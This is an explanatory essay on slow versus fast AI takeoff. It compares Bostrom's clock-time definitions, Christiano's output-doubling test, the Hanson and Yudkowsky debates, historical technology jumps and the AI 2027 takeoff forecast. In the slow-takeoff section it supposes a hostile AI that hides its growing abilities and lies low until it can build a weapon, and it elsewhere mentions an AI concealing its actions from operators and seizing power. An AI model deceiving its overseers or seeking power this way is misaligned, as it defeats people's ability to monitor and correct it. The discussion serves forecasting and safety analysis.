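# Slow and fast AI takeoff: what each predicts about the pace of scientific and economic change

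## What "takeoff" means and how slow and fast are defined

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, speeding up science and the economy. Some writers expect a slow takeoff, with years of visible, growing disruption in which AI reshapes the economy before the most powerful systems exist. Others expect a fast takeoff, in which little changes outwardly until a sudden jump, probably caused by AI systems starting to do AI research. Many economists think output will rise only gradually, however capable AI becomes.

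Part of the disagreement is about what "slow" and "fast" takeoff mean. Barnett (2020) catalogued about a dozen meanings in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because he kept getting unexpected answers when he asked people who argued for slow or fast takeoff what they meant.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and computing power

"Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually mean the same thing, though writers differ on how capable such a system must be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work, across many domains, at least as well as people. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses a stricter definition that covers virtually all cognitive tasks, meaning every part of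 a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes part of a plumber's work, such as working out what is wrong with a pipe from its look and sound, and deciding what to do next.

Forecast dates depend a good deal on how demanding the milestone is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116.

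Superintelligence is a higher level of capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, used "strong superintelligence" to mean an intelligence vastly greater than that of all living people combined.

Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI. Developers need it both to train a system and to run it, so the supply of chips limits how capable a system becomes and how many copies of it can work at once. Davidson notes that a chip renting for $1 an hour performed about 10^14 operations a second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so the computing equivalent of one brain cost roughly $10 an hour, though he cautions that the comparison may not be meaningful. Once a system can do a job, there may soon be a great many copies able to do it. One of his end points for takeoff is the year in which the world's computers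 could run ten billion AGIs.

### Recursive self-improvement, from Good to Vinge

The idea that AI could speed up its own development dates back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

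This loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. It does not require a single machine that rewrites its own code. Eric Drexler, whose work Barnett summarises, treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. His scale runs from the whole world working to improve a system to a lone system improving only itself, with hardly any outside help. People have always used technology to make more technology, so the world is already somewhere on this scale.

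Good argued that each generation of machines can design a better one. How long this takes depends on how hard the next improvement is to find, which he did not estimate. Nearly all of the later dispute about speed concerns that difficulty and the resulting timing.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if such an intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once it drove progress, that progress would include creating still more intelligent entities, each on a shorter time scale than the last.

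His account has elements of both later views. He expected symptoms beforehand, such as the automation of higher and higher levels of work. He also expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had been "just tweaking some parameters". He thought the new era would begin a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two. Vinge also described a scenario in which nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, so hardware progress would level off and the runaway would never start.

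### Takeoff by the clock

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long, in calendar time, a system takes to go from roughly human level to strongly superintelligent. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Barnett explains that the classes are based on what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments can react and developers can test slightly stronger systems one after another. If takeoff lasts only a few hours, people have almost no time to react, and events inside a single project may decide the outcome.

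Other authors use similar words for different lengths of time. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divides takeoffs into only "hard" and "soft", and counts a transition of many months or years as soft. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, counts months or years as slow. A two-year transition is therefore moderate, soft or slow, depending on the source.

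A worse problem is that nobody can say exactly when a takeoff starts or ends. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, calls both AGI and superintelligence slippery terms and prefers to measure takeoff by what happens to physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, those fields then made in each calendar year.

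On the fast view, AI barely speeds up research for some months while it improves its own software, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, self-improvement also requires automating physical work, including chipmaking, so the acceleration is more gradual and visible earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects most sceptics would say that AI might speed up research modestly, or might merely keep it from slowing down.

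### Christiano's output test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output, without using either end point. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

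The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. Kokotajlo makes this explicit in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, which objects to using output as a measure. Without this requirement, the test couldn't distinguish slow takeoff from fast, because any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubles, as long as the economy did not shrink in the other three.

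In his companion post *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI, which is why the test looks at that period. He thinks weaker systems will already have radically transformed the world by then, and that people who expect a fast takeoff believe something makes weaker systems much less useful.

Doubling times are easier to judge as yearly growth. If output doubles in T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year:

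| World output doubles in | Yearly growth | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | Yes, roughly the recent pace |
| 15 years | 4.7% | Yes, the fastest doubling on record, ending in the mid-1970s |
| 4 years | 19% | Never |
| 1 year | 100% | Never |

Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* (2017) uses long-run estimates of world output to list its doublings since the year 0. The first took about a thousand years and the second about six hundred. Doubling times kept falling until one of 15 years ended in 1975, then lengthened again. Davidson, using a different data set, also finds that the shortest doubling took 15 years. So "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense means growth about four times as fast as during the world economy's fastest doubling so far.

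Two invented growth paths show how the test sorts cases. Output starts at 1 on both.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.15 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.38 | 4% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.79 | 6% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.69 | 12% | 1.27 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.38 | 100% | 2.54 |

Output doubles in the fifth year on both paths. Path A is a slow takeoff because output had already more than doubled over the previous four years, growing by a factor of 2.7. Path B is a fast takeoff because output had grown by a factor of only 1.27 over the same period. People on path A would have seen several years of unprecedented growth, while the first three years of path B could be mistaken for a strong business cycle.

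Although path A passes, it would fail Christiano's companion condition, which requires an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, if growth had been 3% until the path began. The first two-year doubling would start early in year 3, and output would have grown by a factor of only about 1.7 over the eight years before that. Growth of about 6% in the years before the path began would have been enough to meet the condition.

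Davidson measures this kind of abruptness by the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If doublings take 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2 throughout, while Davidson's was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly under 2. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four before them, back to 1100, had ratios between 2 and 3.

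Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, looked for fast jumps in history, meaning doublings of output that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He found one plausible case, at the beginning of agriculture around 9000 BC, though records from that time are sparse. Another doubling, in the 300 years after 1300, narrowly fails the test. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled over a slightly earlier 1,200-year period.

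Steady growth in AI output can also produce either a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on its rate. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI may be too small a part of the economy to move the total until just before it dominates. A reply to the post supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, and human output grew a little too, so total output had already more than doubled, which makes this a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as humans. Total output would have risen by only about a quarter over the preceding four years, so this would count as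 a fast takeoff. The dividing line is close to a tripling of AI output each year.

Some views fit the test badly. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of fast takeoff, said he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone more or less at once. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, but only if "the first one-year doubling" could include an AI consuming the solar system in a few days. Barnett points out that output might never double in a single year, which he calls "no takeoff". The gradual-diffusion view belongs in this category.

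### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff by the progress of the machines, whereas Christiano measures it by changes in the world around them. Davidson calls the first capability takeoff and the second impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is about how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is about how long AI takes to go from a significant effect on the world to a transformative one. For the economy, he defines a significant effect as adding about $5 trillion a year to global output, and a transformative one could be a tenfold rise in the rate of growth.

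His main measure for capability is the time between when AI could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over all of them. Each task is weighted by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would pay for themselves and would take less than a year if organisations prioritised them, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. For impact, he measures the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%.

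A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. AI might become superhuman within months while regulation, safety worries and other obstacles keep it out of most workplaces. If those obstacles gave way over many decades, the impact takeoff would be slow. Physical limits could also slow impact. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if buildings, machinery and technology are held constant. Impact could instead accelerate faster than capability if more advanced AI spread with shorter delays than its predecessors did. Davidson's extreme example of this is a world in which regulation blocks nearly all economic use of AI until a hostile AGI suddenly takes power.

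Sarma goes further and argues that a hard takeoff might disturb the world less than a soft one, since more intelligent systems would carry out changes more skillfully. This makes the very large assumption that the designers have given those systems the right goals. His argument also rests on a distinction between how fast machines become more intelligent and how fast people see their surroundings change, and that distinction does not depend on the assumption.

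### Speed and continuity

Speed is how much changes in a given time. Continuity is whether the change follows a path that people could have projected from earlier progress, and CeSIA describes it as a measure of surprise. The two vary independently. If a single score measured AI ability, then in a slow, continuous takeoff it might rise a few points a year for decades, as forecasters had predicted. In a slow, discontinuous takeoff, it might rise slowly for decades except for two jumps that nobody foresaw. In a fast, continuous takeoff, it might double every month, then every week, along a curve that someone had fitted in advance. In a fast, discontinuous takeoff, it might rise in a week by as much as the old trend would have produced in fifty years.

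The last example uses a measure that Barnett takes from Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied sudden jumps in technology. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that happen in one step. The measure depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous hundred years would have been surprised by the industrial revolution.

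Whether a takeoff counts as continuous also depends on what one measures. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier the reactor had been almost critical, so the approach was continuous in a sense, but nobody could infer much about the consequences from that.

Christiano's "slow" describes the shape of the rise more than its length, which has caused years of confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon objects that newcomers hear "slow" as "a long time from now". A smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because AI contributes to further AI progress throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff hardly anyone seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", but the older terms have stuck. From here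 on, "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" without further qualification have Christiano's meaning.

Mixed cases are a serious possibility. Drexler, quoted on the wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff*, thinks that if anything like a fast takeoff happens, it will probably happen in a world already far into a slow one. The first scenario below describes such a case.

| Scenario | Bostrom's clock | Christiano's output test |
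|---|---|---|
| Output grows by 15, 20, 30 and 50% in successive years. A human-level system then becomes superintelligent in three days, and output doubles within a year. | Fast | Slow |
| AI takes thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence, but regulation keeps it out of most work until the end. Output grows by 3, 4, 6 and 12% in the last few years, then by 100%. | Slow | Fast |
| A human-level system becomes superintelligent in three days, but regulation and shortages of equipment hold growth below 10% a year for good. | Fast | Neither, since output never doubles in a year |

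## The case for a slow takeoff

Christiano argues for a slow takeoff on the premises that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a better one. If both are true, someone will build the worse version first, and the better one will arrive in a world that AI has already transformed. Christiano thinks this reasoning has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

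### Christiano's argument

The premises alone leave open whether the worse version will precede the better one by five years or an hour. In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano uses competition to argue for the longer gap. He imagines a developer who can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits in those six months. A rival could also have spent less, sooner, to gain a fairly large military advantage, and then used it to seize what the slower developer was building. This argument assumes that people see AGI coming and invest heavily, which Christiano expects.

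He answers most arguments for a sudden jump by pointing to an intermediate case:

| Reason to expect a jump | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| AI that is great at improving itself will run away. | AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come first, and will run away more slowly. |
| General reasoning appears all at once, past some threshold. | Designers want generality, so they will accept a slow or costly version early, well before AI is transformative. |
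| AGI depends on one missing insight. | This has been uncommon in technology, and past AI applications have depended little on key insights. |
| Businesses can put AGI to work much faster than today's AI. | AI of intermediate ability will take an intermediate time to put to work. |
| Output leaps when the last human leaves a process. | By then the remaining people will be adding modestly to output, so little changes when they go. |

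The most important reply concerns self-improvement, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of AI progress a year, while AI systems contribute 12.5 in the first year and twice as much each year after that. Yearly progress over five years is then 112.5, 125, 150, 200 and 300 units. AI matches the human contribution in the fourth year, but yearly progress has been rising at an increasing rate since the first. Christiano argues that AI overtakes people when it is about as fast as they are. He sees no reason to expect this to happen only once AI can double its abilities in ten seconds.

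Once AI has doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, he suggests, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, these and all later doublings would fit into a single year, so a slow takeoff can end as abruptly as a fast one.

### Hanson's many small innovations

Much of Christiano's position comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued about it with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a second debate, held in person in 2011. Hanson expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and no single moment counted as the start.

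Hanson's main reason is that he expects intelligence to advance through many small improvements, as organisms and industrial economies do. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he contrasts these with academic fields, which often reduce their subjects to simple essences. On his reading of the research, even human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a clearly different architecture.

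If better AI takes thousands of small improvements, and many firms are finding them, one project could get far ahead only by finding an implausibly large share of them itself. During the 2008 debate, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a firm that improves its own tools until it can dominate most industries. Such a firm would need three things that *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) describes as each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. One reader objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would also make fast progress. If so, the three are more likely to occur together than their individual rarity suggests.

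Hanson's record on predicting how people would build AI is poor. He thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. He also admired Cyc, a project to write knowledge into a computer by hand, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him endorsing the view that "architecture is overrated". Systems that learn from data have since done far better than Cyc. Yudkowsky counts Hanson's errors against gradualism as a whole, but Christiano's version doesn't depend on Hanson's views about how AI would be built, because a general learning system can also improve in small steps.

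### How often technology has jumped

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to performance. The group had set out to collect such examples in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from ship sizes to superconductors.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new value of 800 represents a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". They also judged, subjectively, whether the old trend was clear enough for the jump to count as "robust".

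They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large, produced by 63 separate events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. As Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it, each of the ten added more to some measure than another century on the old trend would have. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. Some of the measurements, including two from AI, were:

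| Measure | Event | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released per weight of explosive | Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes | About 1,000 years |
| Ship tonnage | The *Great Eastern* | About 400 years, or 11 |
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | A new compound, 1987 | 140 years |
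| Rating of the best chess program, 1984–2018 | None | None over 10 years |
| Share of images labelled wrongly | AlexNet, a neural network, 2012 | None over 10 years |

The two figures for the *Great Eastern* come from fitting different curves to earlier ships. The ship was four centuries ahead of an exponential trend but 11 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. Anyone who already expects progress to accelerate will therefore find fewer jumps in the same history. The AlexNet result is also weak evidence, since the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to extrapolate from.

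Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as its size, but in none of the six that came closer to tracking what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. Nuclear weapons, for example, released vastly more energy for their weight than earlier explosives but may not have been a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Although six trends is a small sample, the pattern fits Christiano's belief that progress is smoothest on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, which for AI will be usefulness.

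The researchers chose cases that looked like jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. A jump in one technology might not disturb the economy either. A chart reproduced by Astral Codex Ten shows British output rising smoothly through the Industrial Revolution. The study is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will jump suddenly, but only a moderate one, because Yudkowsky claims that AI is an exception like the atomic bomb.

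### Do investors find the path in time?

Christiano's argument depends on investors recognising the route to AGI and funding each profitable step as soon as it is possible, which Yudkowsky doubts they will do. He uses the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for valuable things that people could find out but few yet know (Yudkowsky and Christiano). If the route to AGI is a secret, one project could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million, even if investors were spending heavily on AI in general. He points out that nobody had vaccine factories ready for Covid-19, although they would have been very valuable.

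Yudkowsky's AI example is AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built. Other companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with access to Google's chips was trying to build a system like it. Christiano replies that such jumps happen when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that this one was worth only a few years of progress. Big improvements are easy to find where few people have looked, but he expects AGI to emerge from an industry that has already invested trillions, where they will be much harder to find. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research and development rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

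Yudkowsky answers that even with the trillion dollars invested, the decisive system could be a strange prototype outside the main effort, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was in a world that spent heavily on transport. Christiano thinks a technique that helps with general problem solving would also help with existing uses of machine learning, so someone would already be paying for it. They disagree about what the last few steps require. Heavy investment makes a surprise unlikely if those steps are more of the same engineering, but total spending is weak evidence either way if they need an idea that nobody is funding.

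### Smooth inputs and sudden outputs

Yudkowsky attacks the second premise more directly. He argues that a system can have 95% of its successor's technology and almost none of its effect. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also relies heavily on the example of chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have had far less effect on the world.

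He compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next, multiplied by some factor. If a reactor starts with a thousand neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves almost none after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001, only about 0.2% higher, produces about 22 million. AI that improves itself may have a similar threshold, below which each improvement leads to less than one more of the same size and the process dies out.

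The same arithmetic also supports Christiano's view. With a factor of 1.0001, just past the threshold, 10,000 generations multiply the neutrons by only 2.7. If people adjusted a reactor gradually enough, the reaction would grow slowly before it grew explosively. Christiano argues similarly that if some AI system could explode in a day, a system years earlier could have exploded in a month, and the takeoff would have happened with that earlier system.

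Yudkowsky accepts that mediocre self-improvers come before great ones, but thinks the gap could be a month or an hour rather than years. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. Christiano's longer gap assumes that AI's usefulness will still be growing at roughly its present rate when it catches up with human output. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the argument that worse versions come first.

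Deception could hide the intermediate stage even if it lasts for years. An AI that could conceal 95% of its actions would expect its operators to catch it, so it would have reason to do nothing until it could conceal everything. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hostile AI whose IQ starts at 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before it can build a weapon. Its best strategy is to lie low for a year, during which the economy grows more slowly than the AI's real abilities would allow.

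Yudkowsky also thinks the argument from profits assumes that developers can control the AI. A developer can earn a fortune from a world-transforming system only if the system does what the developer wants. Developers who doubted that it would might sensibly keep it off the market. This objection applies less to AI that is useful but weak enough to supervise, so it matters how much such systems can do for the economy.

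### Regulation

Yudkowsky expects law and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from noticeably raising measured growth, however clever it is. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the remaining time getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would hardly bring it to market sooner. He thinks the company that ends the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later. On this account, only AI powerful enough to get around governments changes economic output much, and it does so all at once.

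Christiano responds that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some places will refuse to build them, but he thinks it unlikely that the whole world will. Yudkowsky is less sure, because every developed country rejects open borders and they all seem to make the same regulatory mistakes. Christiano adds that AI could have a large effect without reaching most businesses. Google was already about 1% of the American economy in 2021, and in his scenario Google and its peers grow to 10–20% of it.

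He concedes that a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. Such barriers let unused ability build up. Regulation therefore only slightly weakens the claim that AI will improve gradually, but it considerably weakens the claim that world output will reflect that improvement.

### What the slow view predicts

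AI revenue should grow across many industries for years before AGI arrives. In 2021, Christiano gave the example of Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing computer code. He guessed that its value would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, as bad coding assistants gave way to slightly better ones. He expected chipmaking to later expand massively, prices for its inputs to soar, and AI revenue to probably reach the trillions. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's view much better than his own.

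Developers should also stay fairly close together, since each is paying for the same kinds of improvement. Astral Codex Ten infers that the usual political and economic competition among many actors would decide the outcome, with nobody in full control. Christiano expected competition to affect chips too. He predicted that Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, would lose its lead and the markup that came with it, which he estimated at ten times. He had already lost one such bet over the previous year, when Nvidia's shares rose by 70% and his other semiconductor holdings by 50%. Yudkowsky noted that the chipmaker TSMC, and Intel before it, had held an advantage even while competitors were investing billions.

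Finally, society should get some warning. The four-year doubling in Christiano's output test would be hard to miss. Developers could test systems slightly below human level and learn from their failures, and governments would have time to act.

People might not make good use of a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky recalls that once rich countries had most of the Covid vaccine they needed, nobody scrambled to build more factories. Hanson told AI Impacts he worries that, because so many people are publicly alarmed about AI too early, the public will have learned to dismiss the alarm as scaremongering when the danger becomes acute.

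## The case for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's older argument for a fast takeoff is that a small change in a mind can have an enormous effect. Most proponents now defend a version that depends more on what happens when AI companies hand their own research over to AI.

### Apes, humans and thresholds

A chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee. As Astral Codex Ten summarises Yudkowsky's argument, the first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI works the same way, developers might enlarge their systems a hundredfold several times with modest results, then do it once more and get a system that can take over the world.

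AI's effects could arrive suddenly even if its underlying ability improved smoothly. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes all of society. The writer Gwern made a similar point about language models. A standard measure of how well they predict text had improved smoothly, but nobody could have said beforehand which score would make them useful. Yudkowsky concludes that smooth trends are little help unless someone knows where along them the important abilities appear. Christiano replied that he would happily make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky proposed.

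The ape comparison also suggests a timescale. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten calls this calculation very forced, and there is no good reason to expect evolution and AI research to progress at the same relative pace.

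Christiano replies that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unmade for millions of years. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. AI developers select for usefulness, so they should find the easy improvements in usefulness early. Astral Codex Ten compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, its sales soar because nobody had been trying to sell anything before.

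Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brain was general enough to build a nuclear reactor. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as general in a "weirdly shallow" way, and saw no reason to assume that a deeper system would arrive in stages, each with a proportionate effect.

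Christiano's reply greatly weakens the comparison for abilities that developers can measure and reward. It is less convincing for abilities that are hard to score, such as judging which research idea is worth pursuing, because developers can't easily select for those.

### Bostrom's relation

Yudkowsky prefers reasoning about how self-improvement works to trading analogies. For example, he recounts a partly hypothetical argument with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double every year or two. Kurzweil expected the law to hold even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the pace reflects how fast human engineers think. If thinking were the only input, minds running a million times faster would need about 47 seconds for a doubling that takes people 18 months. In practice, making and testing the chips would take much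 longer.

Bostrom put the question in a general form in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving an AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise as a promising system attracts money and researchers, and to rise further after what he calls the crossover, when the system itself contributes most of the effort.

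Self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose that a system past the crossover supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and takes a year to double its intelligence for the first time. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Steady gains, with no acceleration |
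| Stays the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential growth |
| Halves | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ | Every later doubling fits within two years of the start |

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might fall suddenly around human level. A project might lack only one insight. Its system would perform poorly until someone had that insight, and could then go from well below human ability to well above it. A system might also combine specialised methods with a general reasoner. While the reasoner's answers are worse than those of the specialised methods, improving it doesn't affect overall performance, so further progress looks difficult. Once its answers are better, each improvement to the reasoner raises the performance of the whole system.

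He also considers resources that are already available when the right software arrives. An AI that could read with understanding might quickly absorb much of what people have written. If plenty of chips were already in use for other purposes, its developer could run many more copies, or faster ones, almost at once.

The reading advantage has largely gone, because developers now train language models on vast amounts of text long before the models reach human level in most work. The hardware argument still applies in a different form, since training a large system takes so many chips that its developer can then use them to run many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates that a leading company could run 200,000 automated researchers in 2027 on 5% of its computing power.

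### A jump inside AI companies

In the current version of the fast view, AI research is among the first kinds of work that AI fully automates. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the expected sequence, in which AI first becomes good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. Within months, it creates training data and practice environments for its successors and finds a way to learn as efficiently as a human. It can then learn other fields with little human data. Less than a year after automating its own improvement, it can transform the world.

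Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies to automate AI research early because the incentives are strong, the relevant data is easy to get, and the work depends on cognitive skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen before the rest of the economy has time to respond.

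Whether fast progress in AI research would carry over to other fields is less certain. Transformer reports that artificially generated data has so far worked fairly well for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but that AI will probably need new methods to learn from as few examples as people do.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. They assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training stays fixed from then on. For each milestone, they estimate how long people alone would take to reach the next one, and how much AI would speed up the research. A simulation combines the two, with the speed-up rising between milestones. The table gives their central estimates:

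| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of AI software research | Time to next milestone, people only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder on AI research tasks, much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all AI research work | 25 times | 19 years | 0.3 years |
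| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best human | 250 times | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than the best human | 2,000 times | | |

The superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because people must still choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the gain to come from better use of chips. Fast coding would let a company concentrate its computing power on one urgent project at a time, which they think would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments, fewer wasted runs and more informative tests would each speed it up by a smaller factor. They lower their estimate slightly because copies of one system may share blind spots.

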